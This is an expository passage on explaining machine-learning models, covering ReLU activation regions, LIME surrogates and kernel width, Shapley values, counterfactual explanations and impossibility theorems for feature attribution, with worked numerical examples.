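The credit network takes 35 features of each applicant and has four hidden layers of 40 units, with 6,401 weights and constants in all. The linear formula for one region has 36 numbers, but it holds only under its domain condition. Written out in full, that condition consists of 160 inequalities, one for each hidden unit, each with 36 numbers. The restricted explanans therefore has 5,796 numbers, about nine-tenths as many as the whole network.

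Many of the inequalities may be redundant. Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026), in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, remove the redundant ones when explaining the decisions of networks that control autonomous systems. They take the inequalities for the input's region and add others stating that the chosen action scores higher than each alternative. For every inequality a·x ≤ c, they then find the largest value a·x can reach while all the others hold. They delete the inequality if that value is no greater than c, because the others then guarantee it. The remaining inequalities explain the decision exactly throughout the part of the region where the network chooses that action. But Woods and colleagues concede that this explanation is arguably not very satisfying, because the constraints are numerous and complex.

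The number of inequalities that remain depends mainly on the number of inputs. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) proves that in a fully connected ReLU network with d inputs, the regions have on average at most 2d sides, however many units the network has. (The proof excludes exceptional weight settings that have probability zero.) In networks with 5 inputs and 64 hidden units, Gaines and Bi counted about 5 million regions, averaging 9.8 sides. For the credit network, the bound on the average is 70 inequalities, or 2,520 numbers. Its actual conditions may well be longer, because the average includes regions that contain no data. In the networks that Gaines and Bi trained on house prices and two collections of images, regions containing training data tended to have more than 2d sides.

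Narrowing the explanation again, to a box entirely inside the region, can shorten the condition. Such a box exists around any input in the region's interior, and the lowest and highest value of each feature are enough to describe it. For the credit network, this description takes 70 numbers. The same linear formula holds throughout the box, but the box covers fewer applicants than the region, and the regions are already small. Sudjianto and colleagues found 7,423 regions among roughly 7,900 training applicants, and 98% of these regions contained applicants from only one class.

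Conversely, one can combine the formulas for all the regions into a global explanation. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) does this by rewriting a network as a decision tree, with a linear formula for each activation pattern. Such an explanation may be far longer than the network, because a deep network uses the same weights in many regions. Montúfar and colleagues compare this reuse to folding a sheet of paper. Taking the absolute value of both coordinates of a point folds the plane along its two axes, so all four quadrants land on one, and whatever later layers compute on that quadrant applies to all four.

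Folding can also make a single local rule longer than the global one. Consider the function |x₁| + |x₂| + … + |x₂₀|. A network needs only 40 ReLUs to compute it, but the function has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, linear regions. The global rule is to add up the absolute values. A local rule covers only one of these regions, and it has to specify which of the twenty inputs are positive and which are negative, then add the first group and subtract the second.

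### Complexity, smoothness and dimension

*The Limits of AI Explainability* gives a more general treatment of when narrowing makes an explanation simpler. It measures the complexity of an explanation g by its Kolmogorov complexity K(g), the length in bits of the shortest program that computes g. For a model f, ε(k) is the lowest error that any g with K(g) ≤ k can reach or approach, and κ(δ) is the lowest complexity of any g with error at most δ.

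An exact explanation of the whole function cannot be simpler than the function. If g agrees with f on every input, they are the same function and have the same shortest program, of length K(f). An explanation shorter than K(f) must therefore have some error or cover fewer inputs. But a network can be longer than the shortest program for its function, so an exact explanation can still be simpler than the network. For example, a network with a million units might compute |x|, and the two-clause rule would be much simpler and still cover every input.

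For a local explanation, the paper defines the error around an input x₀ as

ε_local(k, x₀) = inf over g with K(g) ≤ k of the largest distance between f(x) and g(x) for x in N(x₀),

where N(x₀) is a neighbourhood of x₀. The paper's lemma comparing average local error with global error depends on measuring the global error by the worst case as well.

The lemma can fail if the global error is an average. Suppose a model has 100 equally likely inputs, arranged in a circle, and outputs 1 for one of them and 0 for the rest. If only constant explanations are simple enough, the best global one is 0, with an average error of 0.01. Suppose also that each input has a neighbourhood of ten inputs. Ten of the neighbourhoods contain the exceptional input, and in each of those the best constant is 1/2, with a worst-case error of 1/2. The error in the other 90 is 0, so the average local error is 0.05, five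 times the global error.

To say how complexity grows, the paper assumes that f is Lipschitz continuous, which means that its output changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs. It also assumes that each of the d inputs lies between 0 and 1. One can then cut the space into mᵈ small cubes and use the value of f at the centre of each cube as a constant for the whole cube. The error is at most L√d/(2m), which leads to the bound

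κ(δ) = O((L/δ)ᵈ log(L/δ)).

For L = 1 and a permitted error of 0.1, this construction needs 64 cubes for a function of two inputs and about 1.1 trillion for a function of ten. These figures are upper limits, and a particular function may be much simpler. The paper also states a lower bound that grows with dimension for every Lipschitz function. This cannot be right, because a constant function is Lipschitz and takes one number to describe. Such a bound can hold only for the hardest functions in the class.

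For a local explanation on a ball of radius r, the paper gives a bound of O(log(Lr/δ)), which does not grow exponentially with dimension. The argument works if r is at most δ/L. The output then changes by no more than δ across the ball, so the constant f(x₀) is accurate enough, and storing it takes on the order of log(L/δ) bits. For larger balls, the paper divides the ball into smaller ones and describes a program that returns the right constant for each. The paper does not count the bits needed to store these constants, and the number of constants can again grow exponentially with dimension.

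Even where the local result holds, the explanation can cover only a small share of the input space when there are many inputs. With L = 1 and δ = 0.1, the ball has a radius of 0.1, so it can fill about 3% of the space with two inputs, but only about a quarter of a billionth with ten. The definition of local error also leaves the domain condition out of the complexity k, which includes the program for g(x) = x but not the description of the neighbourhood where it holds. This omission matters little for a ball, which can be described by a centre and a radius, but for an activation region it would leave out most of the explanation.

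### Where narrowing brings little

Narrowing works well for the lender's model from the previous section, which approves applicants who have a high income and either no debts or a guarantor. Among applicants with no debts, the rule is just to approve those with a high income. The condition on debts makes another feature, the guarantor, irrelevant.

Restricting the inputs does not always make an explanation simpler. Consider a parity model, which reads 20 bits and outputs 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. Changing any one bit flips the output. The global rule is short and covers all 1,048,576 inputs. If one fixes the first ten bits, 1,024 inputs remain, but one still has to count the ones among the other ten bits, and reverse the answer if the fixed bits contain an odd number of ones. This rule is no simpler, and the explanation also has to list the ten fixed bits. Fixing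 19 bits does give a simpler rule, that the output equals the last bit or its opposite, but the explanation then has to list 19 bits and covers only two inputs.

Looking at similar inputs does not help either. The 20 inputs that differ from a given input x₀ in exactly one bit all have the opposite output. The constant that best fits all 21 inputs is therefore right for those 20 but wrong for x₀, the input to be explained.

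Parity satisfies the smoothness assumption on strings of bits with L = 1, because two different strings are at least a distance of 1 apart and their outputs differ by at most 1. The local bound in *The Limits of AI Explainability* therefore applies to a ball of radius δ around x₀. But for any permitted error below 1, that ball contains no input except x₀, so the constant explanation just restates the output for x₀.

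## Fitting a simple model around one input

Reading a linear formula off a ReLU network gives an exact local rule, but it requires the network's weights, and the condition specifying where the rule applies may be too long for anyone to use. One can instead run the model on many inputs near the one in question and fit a simple function, called a surrogate, to the outputs. This works for any kind of model, including one that people can query but not inspect. However, the surrogate usually matches the model only roughly, and someone has to decide which inputs count as near.

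### LIME step by step

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced the best-known method of this kind, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. One of their examples is a classifier that labels newsgroup posts as being about Christianity or atheism. Suppose someone asks why it labeled a post x as being about atheism.

LIME first creates perturbed versions of the post x by keeping a random selection of its distinct words and deleting the rest. For each perturbed post z, a list z′ of ones and zeros records which words remain. (With images, LIME divides the picture into patches of similar pixels and greys out some of the patches.) LIME then runs the classifier on every perturbed post and records f(z), the probability of atheism.

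The next step is to weight the perturbed posts by how close they are to the original. The weight of z is

π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²),

where D is a distance and σ is called the kernel width. The original post has a weight of 1. A post at distance σ has a weight of about 0.37, and a post at distance 2σ has a weight of about 0.02.

Finally, LIME fits the surrogate g. Among a class of simple models, it looks for the one that minimises

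L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z)(f(z) − g(z′))².

L is the weighted error and Ω is a penalty for complexity. In the newsgroup example, g is linear, so it gives each word a score and adds up the scores of the words present. The penalty is zero if at most K words have non-zero scores, and infinite otherwise. Finding the best K words would take too long, so LIME selects words with the lasso, a kind of regression that sets many scores to zero. It then refits their scores by least squares.

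The result is a list of K words with their scores. The newsgroup classifier correctly classified 94% of the posts held back from training, but the explanation of one prediction included the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are unrelated to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. This gives a developer good reason to doubt that the classifier will do as well on posts from elsewhere.

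LIME perturbs the post only by deleting words, so g doesn't show what the classifier would have done if the post had also mentioned a church. Many of the perturbed posts are strings of words that nobody would write, so they don't belong in an explanation of how the classifier treats real posts.

### How the width changes the explanation

The network that computes |x| shows how much the fitted model depends on the neighbourhood. Suppose we explain the network's output at x = 1 by fitting a straight line to three equally weighted samples, at 1 − w, 1 and 1 + w.

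If w = 0.5, the samples are 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and the network's outputs are the same three numbers. The best line is g(x) = x, which has a slope of 1 and fits exactly.

If w = 3, the samples are −2, 1 and 4, with outputs 2, 1 and 4. The average output is 7/3, and the least-squares slope is

((−3) × 2 + 0 × 1 + 3 × 4) / (9 + 0 + 9) = 1/3.

The best line is g(x) = x/3 + 2. At x = 1 it gives 7/3, but the network outputs 1. For any w above 1, the slope is 1/w and the fitted value at 1 is (2w + 1)/3. As w grows, the slope approaches 0, which suggests that x hardly matters, even though x is the network's only input.

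Both lines are correct fits. The line for w = 0.5 describes how the output responds to small changes around 1, and the line for w = 3 describes the average trend between −2 and 4. The choice of width therefore partly determines what is being explained, and so does the choice of distance measure. If a lender measures applicants' incomes in pounds and their ages in years, a £1,000 difference in income outweighs any difference in age, so applicants who earn about the same count as close whatever their ages.

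LIME's kernel, exp(−D²/σ²), also never reaches zero. Every possible sample therefore has some influence on the fit, however small, and users have to choose a boundary to say which inputs the explanation covers. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) accordingly recommends describing the region where a surrogate is valid and checking how well it fits there, using a measure such as R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate accounts for. In the example, R² is 1 for w = 0.5 and 0.43 for w = 3.

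A narrow kernel cannot make up for a lack of nearby samples. Weighting the earlier samples −2, 1 and 4 with a kernel of width 1 gives the outer two weights of about 0.0001 and improves the fitted value at 1 from 7/3 to 1.0005. But the slope is still 1/3, because it depends only on the outer samples. Adding samples at 0.5 and 1.5 raises the slope to 0.996. With the same five samples and a kernel of width 3, the slope is only 0.38.

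### Local features hidden by global ones

LIME itself had this problem. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* that, for tables of numbers, LIME drew its samples from a normal distribution with the mean and spread of the whole dataset, whatever input it was explaining. Closeness to that input affected only the samples' weights. The researchers argued that features with influence across the whole dataset would then hide features that matter only in a small area.

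Their first test used 1,000 points in two interlocking half-moons, one for each class. They trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, and used LIME to explain its predictions for three points in different places. The forest's boundary between the classes ran in a different direction near each point, but LIME's three lines had similar slopes, close to that of a single line fitted to the whole dataset.

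To measure the problem, they drew new points uniformly from a ball around the input and used AUC to measure how well the surrogate's outputs matched the forest's classes. For the three half-moon points, LIME's surrogates did worse in small balls than in large ones, though a local explanation should do better close to the input.

Laugel and colleagues also tried a method that searches outwards from the input until it finds the nearest point that the model puts in the other class, then draws all its samples from a ball around that point. They compared it with LIME at its default width and at a narrower width chosen separately for each dataset. The table gives the average AUC for random forests trained on four real datasets, in balls with a radius of 5% of the distance from the input to the farthest point in the dataset.

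| Dataset | LIME, default width | LIME, narrower width | Sampling at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit card default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Popularity of online news | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Narrowing the kernel helped little on these datasets and slightly worsened results on the tennis data. On the half-moons, it raised the average from 0.89 to 0.96, almost as much as sampling at the boundary, which raised it to 0.97.

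The default kernel localises so weakly partly because its width grows with the square root of the number of features, multiplied by 0.75. Suppose there are 100 independent features, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and the input has the average value for every feature. The squared distance from the input to a random sample then averages 100, with a standard deviation of about 14. With a kernel width of 7.5, about two-thirds of the samples get weights between 0.13 and 0.22. These weights are similar, even though almost none of the samples are close to the input.

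Sampling at the boundary gives a better description of where the class changes, but it also changes what the surrogate explains. If the nearest boundary is far from the input, the ball of samples may not contain the input, so the surrogate may not cover the prediction that someone asked about.

Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, show the opposite error, in which LIME gives a score to a feature with no local effect. Their model outputs a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ when x₆ is zero or negative, and a₃x₃ + a₄x₄ when x₆ is positive. For an input with x₆ = −1, small changes to x₃ do not change the output. But if the features vary independently and a tenth of the kernel's weight falls on samples where x₆ is positive, the best linear fit gives x₃ a coefficient of a₃/10. Amoukou and Brunel find the same fault in Shapley values, another way of scoring features.

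### Choosing the neighbourhood

Nobody has a general rule for choosing the kernel width. *Green LIME* (2025) notes that the width should be small where the model is highly non-linear, but someone who needs LIME usually doesn't know where that is.

When the kernel width is very small, most samples get weights close to zero, and the fit depends on the few that fall near the input. Another run draws different samples and may produce different scores, a problem researchers call instability. *ABLE* (2025) defines a stable explanation as one that changes little when the input changes slightly or when the sampling starts from a different random seed, and it treats stability and local fidelity as separate requirements. They can conflict, because a wider kernel uses more of the samples, which makes the scores steadier but less local. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME's many variants,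 includes OptiLIME, which sets the width automatically to balance stability and local fidelity.

Another approach is to choose the samples more carefully so that fewer are wasted. *Green LIME* borrows from the statistical theory of experimental design, which concerns where to take the most informative measurements. *ABLE* builds its neighbourhood from pairs of very similar inputs that the model classifies differently, which resembles Laugel and colleagues' sampling at the boundary. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) fits the linear surrogate by Bayesian regression, which gives each feature a score and a measure of its uncertainty. A reader can use that measure to judge whether another run might change the scores, but not whether a straight line was a suitable choice. With enough samples spread between −2 and 4, the uncertainty about the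 slope of the line fitted to |x| would almost disappear, but the line would still be wrong at x = 1.

*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) replaces the line with a more flexible surrogate. A surrogate with one branch for positive numbers and one for negative numbers would fit |x| exactly in a neighbourhood of any width. However, it would be the same two-clause rule that describes the whole network, so choosing a neighbourhood would not have made the explanation any simpler.

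In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) require the surrogate to match the model's output exactly at the input, which they call anchoring, and to use at most k features. In their example, a model sets the interest rate on an applicant's loan at 8%. An anchored explanation with two features attributes −3 percentage points to the applicant's low debts and +11 to a short credit history, which add up to 8%. LIME's scores need not add up to the model's output, and in Koriche and colleagues' experiments its surrogates systematically failed to match the model at the input.

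Their features are all yes-or-no, and a number c sets how tightly the samples cluster around the input. Each feature of a sample differs from the input's with probability 1/(1 + eᶜ). With 20 features, a sample differs in 10 of them on average when c = 0 and in about 2.4 when c = 2. For a classifier, they define the relevance error as the chance that a sample with the same surrogate score as the input belongs to a different class. They prove that

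relevance error ≤ (1 + e⁻ᶜ)ᵏ × fidelity error,

where the fidelity error is the average squared difference between the outputs of surrogate and model, divided by four. For k = 5, the multiplier is 32 when c = 0 but only 1.9 when c = 2. A small fidelity error therefore guarantees much more in a tight neighbourhood than across the whole input space. In the experiments LIME sometimes had a lower fidelity error, which Koriche and colleagues attribute to its freedom to miss the output for the input, but their own methods consistently had a lower relevance error.

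Anchoring makes the surrogate match the network at one input but doesn't ensure that it matches at nearby inputs. A line fitted to the samples −2, 1 and 4 and forced through the network's output at x = 1 still has a slope of 1/3. At x = 2, the line gives 4/3, while the network outputs 2.

### Localising and approximating

The two fits to |x| are simple for different reasons. With w = 0.5, every sample is positive, so the rule g(x) = x is exact there and the simplification comes entirely from narrowing the range. With w = 3, narrowing the range doesn't simplify the rule, because a correct rule for the inputs from −2 to 4 still needs both clauses. The line is simpler than that rule only because it is inaccurate. Localising reduces the number of inputs that an explanation covers, while approximating reduces how accurately it describes the outputs. One can also approximate without localising,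 by fitting a small decision tree to a model's outputs over its whole domain.

LIME usually does both, which is a problem for the subset definition. The explananda of a full explanation of the network include "the network outputs 1 for 1". The line for w = 3 implies that the network outputs 7/3 for 1. That statement is false, so it isn't in D, and the line's explanation is not local relative to the full one. A much smaller error would have the same effect. Erasmus and colleagues write that after fitting a local model, one can check that the new explanation is local relative to the old one, but most surrogates would fail this check if it were taken literally.

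Treating localisation and approximation as separate steps avoids this. Erasmus and colleagues suggest this separation when they describe such methods as localising an explanation and then approximating the localised version. Let E be the explanation of everything the model f does. Localising E gives E₁, which uses f itself to explain the true outputs within a region, so E₁ is local relative to E. Approximating E₁ gives E₂, in which the surrogate g replaces f. Neither E₁ nor E₂ need be a subset of the other. Their outputs only have to be similar by some measure, such as the squared difference between f and g summed over the region.

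This describes what researchers do but leaves open what E₂ explains, given that some of its conclusions are false. Erasmus and colleagues say only that when one explanation approximates another, there is some reason to think that understanding the first will help us understand the second, and they accept that similarity does not guarantee this.

It is also possible to keep a single step by explaining less precise statements. Suppose g is never more than ε away from f in a region A. Then the following premise is true:

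for every x in A, f(x) lies between g(x) − ε and g(x) + ε.

The explanation follows from a full description of the model, and from it we can deduce roughly what the model outputs for any input in A. The new explananda, such as "the network's output for 1 lies between 0.8 and 1.2", are not members of D, but members of D imply them. If we count implied statements, as we had to for general patterns, the explanation is local relative to the full one.

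When a surrogate's error is bounded, the most useful conclusion it supports is often which class the network assigns. Suppose the mammogram network calls an image dense whenever its score is above 0.5, and the surrogate is accurate to within 0.2. If the surrogate gives a score of 0.8, the network's score is at least 0.6, so the grade must be dense. A surrogate score of 0.6 doesn't settle the grade, because the network's score could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8.

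This approach needs a bound on the error at every input in the region, not just on the average error. *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (2024) fixes the required accuracy and looks for the largest box around the input in which the surrogate achieves it. For the surrogate g(x) = x at x = 1 and a permitted error of 0.2, the box runs from −0.1 to 2.1. The surrogate is exact for positive inputs, but at −0.1 it gives −0.1 where the network gives 0.1. With a black box, no finite number of queries can prove that the bound holds at every point, so the method certifies the box only approximately. The bound may also be too loose to be useful. Between −2 and 4, the line x/3 + 2 is wrong by as much as 2, so the bound implies only that the output for 1 lies between 1/3 and 13/3.

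Without a bound, an explanation can use a statistical premise instead, such as that 98% of nearby applicants with the same surrogate score get the same decision. Koriche and colleagues' relevance error is a statistic of this kind. An explanation that uses such a premise is inductive-statistical.

### Whether an imperfect imitation can explain

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, rejects the whole approach. She writes that "explanations must be wrong" because a perfect surrogate could replace the original model, an argument Páez borrowed from her. If a surrogate agrees with the model 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are incorrect, and a user who cannot tell which ones has no reason to trust any of them.

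This argument is much weaker against local explanations. The rule "for every x > 0, the network outputs x" matches the network perfectly where it applies, but the network is still needed for negative numbers. The user can also check whether the surrogate agrees with the model on a particular case by comparing their outputs, though it is harder to establish that they agree across the neighbourhood.

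Rudin also argues that a surrogate can match a model's predictions and still explain them falsely. COMPAS is a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a model that uses race can make similar predictions to one that uses only age and criminal history. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS depends on race only through these correlations. If so, a defendant told "the model predicts that you will be arrested because you are black" would be given a false explanation, even if the surrogate reproduced the prediction correctly. She proposes calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions", and using models simple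 enough to need no surrogate whenever the stakes are high.

LIME's perturbations offer some protection here. ProPublica relied on records of real people, whose race, age and criminal history vary together. Someone able to query COMPAS could change one of these and leave the others fixed. If the program ignores race everywhere, a fit to independently perturbed samples will give race a score close to zero. But the protection is incomplete. Amoukou and Brunel's two-part model shows that a feature can still get a score when the model uses it only away from the input being explained.

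The philosopher Will Fleisher accepts that surrogates compute something different from the original model and sometimes give different outputs, but argues that they can still provide understanding. Scientists often use models they know to be false. The ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas as if its molecules did not interact, yet students who learn it understand gases better. Fleisher calls such deliberate falsehoods idealisations, and argues that LIME's surrogates contain them too. A linear formula is simple enough to follow, a score of zero marks a feature that makes no important difference, and the restriction to nearby inputs focuses on small changes, which are often the ones an applicant could make. Páez had earlier drawn a similar parallel with scientific models in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020).

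The comparison is limited because the ideal gas law models a gas, whereas a surrogate models another model. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even a perfectly faithful account of a perfectly accurate model supports conclusions only about the model. A surrogate that highlights one patch of a mammogram may show what the network relies on, but only independent evidence can show that the patch has anything to do with how dense tissue forms.

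Rudin and Fleisher disagree less than they seem to, because she is mainly concerned with whether surrogates are true and he with whether people can learn from them. Rudin's conclusion that surrogates never explain depends on two assumptions: that every premise of an explanation must be true, as Hempel and Oppenheim required, and that surrogates have no true version. The ideal gas law, stated without qualification, also fails the truth requirement, and a surrogate can meet it if it is given with a condition on the inputs it covers and a bound on its error. The COMPAS example is a stronger objection to surrogates, because no error bound on the outputs would make a false claim about race true.

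On Fleisher's account, the falsehoods in a surrogate must be harmless for the user's purpose, and the user must have some idea of where they are. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) similarly defends imperfect explanations on condition that people remain aware of where and how they depart from the model. Physicists know roughly when the ideal gas law breaks down, but users of LIME often have no comparable knowledge of their surrogate. Its zeros can mislead them, since a feature may score zero because it makes no difference nearby or only because LIME had already chosen K others. For the |x| network, the line fitted with w = 0.5 satisfies Fleisher's conditions if the user knows that it fails for negative inputs. The line fitted with w = 100 has a slope of 0.01, and anyone who took that as a sign that x is unimportant would misunderstand the network.

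## Explaining a single prediction

A surrogate describes how a model behaves near an input, but applicants or patients who ask for an explanation usually want to know about one output. The set of statements to be explained, D′, then contains only one, such as "the lender's model refuses applicant A". An explanation of that statement alone is local relative to every other explanation that covers it.

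Erasmus and colleagues add that explanations of a single classification provide counterfactual information, because they identify features that would change the output if someone intervened on them. So an explanation of the prediction for one input usually involves other inputs as well. Methods differ mainly in which other inputs they use.

Explanation methods also differ in which question they answer. Suppose a model gives applicant A a 30% chance of repaying a loan, the average applicant gets 60%, and the lender refuses anyone below 50%. A might ask why the output is 30%, why it is 30 points below the average, or why the lender refused the loan instead of approving it. Someone with the model's weights and A's details can deduce the 30%, but not the 30-point gap, because the average depends on the other applicants. Explaining the refusal takes less information than explaining either number,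 since any output below 50% would have led to it.

### Gradients

The gradient of f at x gives, for each feature, the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. A gradient attribution uses these rates as scores. For a network that computes |x|, the input gets a score of 1 at x = 1 and −1 at x = −1.

For a ReLU network, the gradient at x is the vector of coefficients w̃ in the linear formula for x's region. A gradient attribution therefore omits the formula's constant and, more importantly, the conditions that define the region, so a reader can't tell how far from x the coefficients apply. For a decision tree with a constant output on each branch, the gradient is zero at almost every input, even for the features that determine the output.

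### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) treats features as the players. For each set S of features, let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in S keep their values from x and the rest take random values from a background distribution, usually the training data. With d features, the score of feature j is

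φ_j = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out j. The second bracket is the change in the average output when j joins S. The weights make φ_j the average of these changes over all the orders in which the features could join.

Take a model that outputs 1 if two yes-or-no features both equal 1, and 0 otherwise. We want to explain its output for (1, 1), with two independent fair coin flips as the background. With neither feature fixed, the average output is 0.25. Fixing either feature at 1 raises it to 0.5, and fixing both raises it to 1. So

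φ₁ = ½(0.5 − 0.25) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.375,

and φ₂ is the same by symmetry. Together the scores make 0.75, which is exactly the difference between the output of 1 and the average of 0.25. Shapley values always add up in this way, a property known as efficiency or completeness:

φ₁ + … + φ_d = f(x) − E f(X).

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, conclude that the scores explain why the output is f(x) rather than the average output, E(f(x)). They point out that the model may not output this average for any input. The model here outputs only 0 and 1, so nobody who knew it would have expected the average, 0.25.

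The scores explain how a prediction differs from the average output over the whole background distribution, so they can depend on inputs far from the one explained. Suppose we change the model's output from 0 to 1 for (0, 0), which differs from (1, 1) in every feature. The other three outputs stay the same, but the average rises to 0.5 and each score for (1, 1) falls to 0.25. Changing the background has a similar effect. If each feature equals 1 nine times out of ten, the original model's average output is 0.81, and each score for (1, 1) is only 0.095.

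SHAP is local only in the sense that it scores the features of one input, so Erasmus and colleagues don't describe it well when they group it with LIME as a method that approximates a model in the neighbourhood of an input. SHAP explains the gap between the model's output for that input and the average output. This gap follows from a full account of the model and the background data, but not from an account of the one output alone.

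### Choosing the comparison

In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) argue that Shapley methods disagree because each compares the input with a different reference distribution. They argue that the person asking should choose the reference deliberately, to pose a specific question. In the two-feature model, changing the reference changes the scores. If the only reference is (0, 1), the first feature gets a score of 1 and the second gets 0, because the input differs from the reference only in the first feature. If the only reference is (0, 0), each feature gets 0.5.

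*Joint Distribution-Informed Shapley Values for Sparse Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) describes a version of Shapley values that uses a separate reference distribution of counterfactual points for each input. This is probably more useful to a refused loan applicant, since most refused applicants want to know what separates them from those who got a loan, and care little about the average.

### Counterfactual explanations

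*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed explaining a prediction with a counterfactual. A counterfactual explanation gives the actual values of some features and other values that would have produced a different output if the remaining features had stayed the same. Ideally, it changes as little as possible. In the paper's example, a lender tells an applicant that the loan was refused because their annual income was £30,000, and that an income of £45,000 would have secured it.

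To find one, Wachter and colleagues search for an input x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where y′ is the desired output and d is a distance. They increase λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

The result depends heavily on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. For one student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, they searched for changes that would raise the prediction to the average. With ordinary squared distance, the search returned a grade average of 8.4, far outside the normal range. The researchers then divided the change in each feature by a measure of that feature's spread and added up the results. With this distance, the search kept the grade average at 2.7 and returned an exam score of 34.9.

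For both Black students in their examples, the search also changed the student's race to white, which shows that the network's predictions for them depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of what the output depends on. For example, the lender's rule from earlier sections refuses an applicant with a high income, debts and no guarantor. The applicant could reverse the refusal by either clearing the debts or finding a guarantor. Neither counterfactual involves income, but neither change would help an applicant whose income was low.

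### Whether a counterfactual explains on its own

Stefan Buijsman argues that a counterfactual explains only when it suggests a generalisation that covers both the actual case and the imagined one. Suppose a baseball breaks a window, and someone explains this by saying that the window would have survived a slower ball. Buijsman thinks this works only because we infer from it that glass breaks when something hits it above a certain speed. He compares it with another true counterfactual, that the window would have survived if the Earth had been much more massive. This one explains very little until somebody adds that stronger gravity would have pulled the ball to the ground before it reached the window.

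Buijsman also gives a case in which the change is small, because one might object that a different mass for the Earth is too remote a possibility. An image classifier labelled a picture of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel as a banana, but labelled it correctly when the shovel was red or blue. The counterfactual about the red shovel is true and close to the original, but we still can't tell from it whether the classifier calls any mostly yellow picture a banana or whether only this shape in yellow has that effect.

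Buijsman's requirement comes from James Woodward's account of explanation, in which an explanation must include a generalisation that holds for the actual case and for at least one case with a different outcome. The rule that every applicant with a high income and no debts gets approval would not meet this requirement on its own, because it covers no refusals. Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions would allow it. The dispute over counterfactuals is therefore partly about whether an explanation has to show what would have changed the outcome.

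The case for counterfactuals without a generalisation is strongest when the purpose is to change a decision. Wachter and colleagues want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and learn what to change to get a different one. A loan applicant with the third aim needs to know a change that would work but can do without the lender's rule, so the lender does not have to disclose how its model works.

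Even so, acting on a counterfactual usually takes a small generalisation. The applicant may end up earning £47,000, while the counterfactual only covers £45,000. Most people would assume that a higher income cannot hurt, which is a reasonable guess about lenders but not guaranteed for a complicated model. Taking a better-paid job may also change other features, such as time with the current employer. Wachter and colleagues suggest calculating the effect of such changes together. Buijsman seems right that the applicant relies on some rule, but here the rule only has to cover the outcomes the applicant might realistically reach.

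### What attribution scores cannot tell a user

Many people use attribution scores to answer the same practical questions, for example by taking a positive score for income as a sign that earning more would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that scores from a large class of methods cannot support this inference in general.

Their theorem covers methods that are linear and, in the sense above, complete. Linearity requires that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input to x, then multiplies the average for each feature by the change in that feature from the baseline to x.

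If a model has only one feature, completeness alone fixes that feature's score at f(x) − E f(X). Suppose the background is uniform between −2 and 2. The models |x| and 2 − |x| then both have an average output of 1. Both also output 1 at x = 1, so x gets a score of 0 in each. But a small increase in x raises the output of the first model and lowers that of the second. Someone who sees only the output and the score cannot tell whether increasing x would raise or lower the output, and may wrongly conclude that x has no effect.

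A model can be constructed to have any score and any behaviour near x by keeping its outputs near x fixed and raising or lowering those elsewhere until the average gives the desired score. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, since a model may depend on only one of them.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's task as a test between two hypotheses, such as "raising this feature raises the output" and "raising it lowers the output". Specificity is the lowest probability, over all models that fit the first hypothesis, that the user correctly accepts it. Sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models that fit the second, that the user correctly rejects the first. Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for each. For every rule that relies only on the scores,

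specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1,

which is no better than guessing. The same holds for deciding whether the output is sensitive to a feature at all, as when a hospital wants to know if a network reacts to a watermark on an X-ray.

The theorem has two main assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around its value in x, and that some of the background falls outside the neighbourhood the user asks about. The second is that the possible models include ones that behave in either of the two ways near x and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Reasonably large ReLU networks satisfy this second assumption, but linear models do not, and most attribution methods describe linear models correctly.

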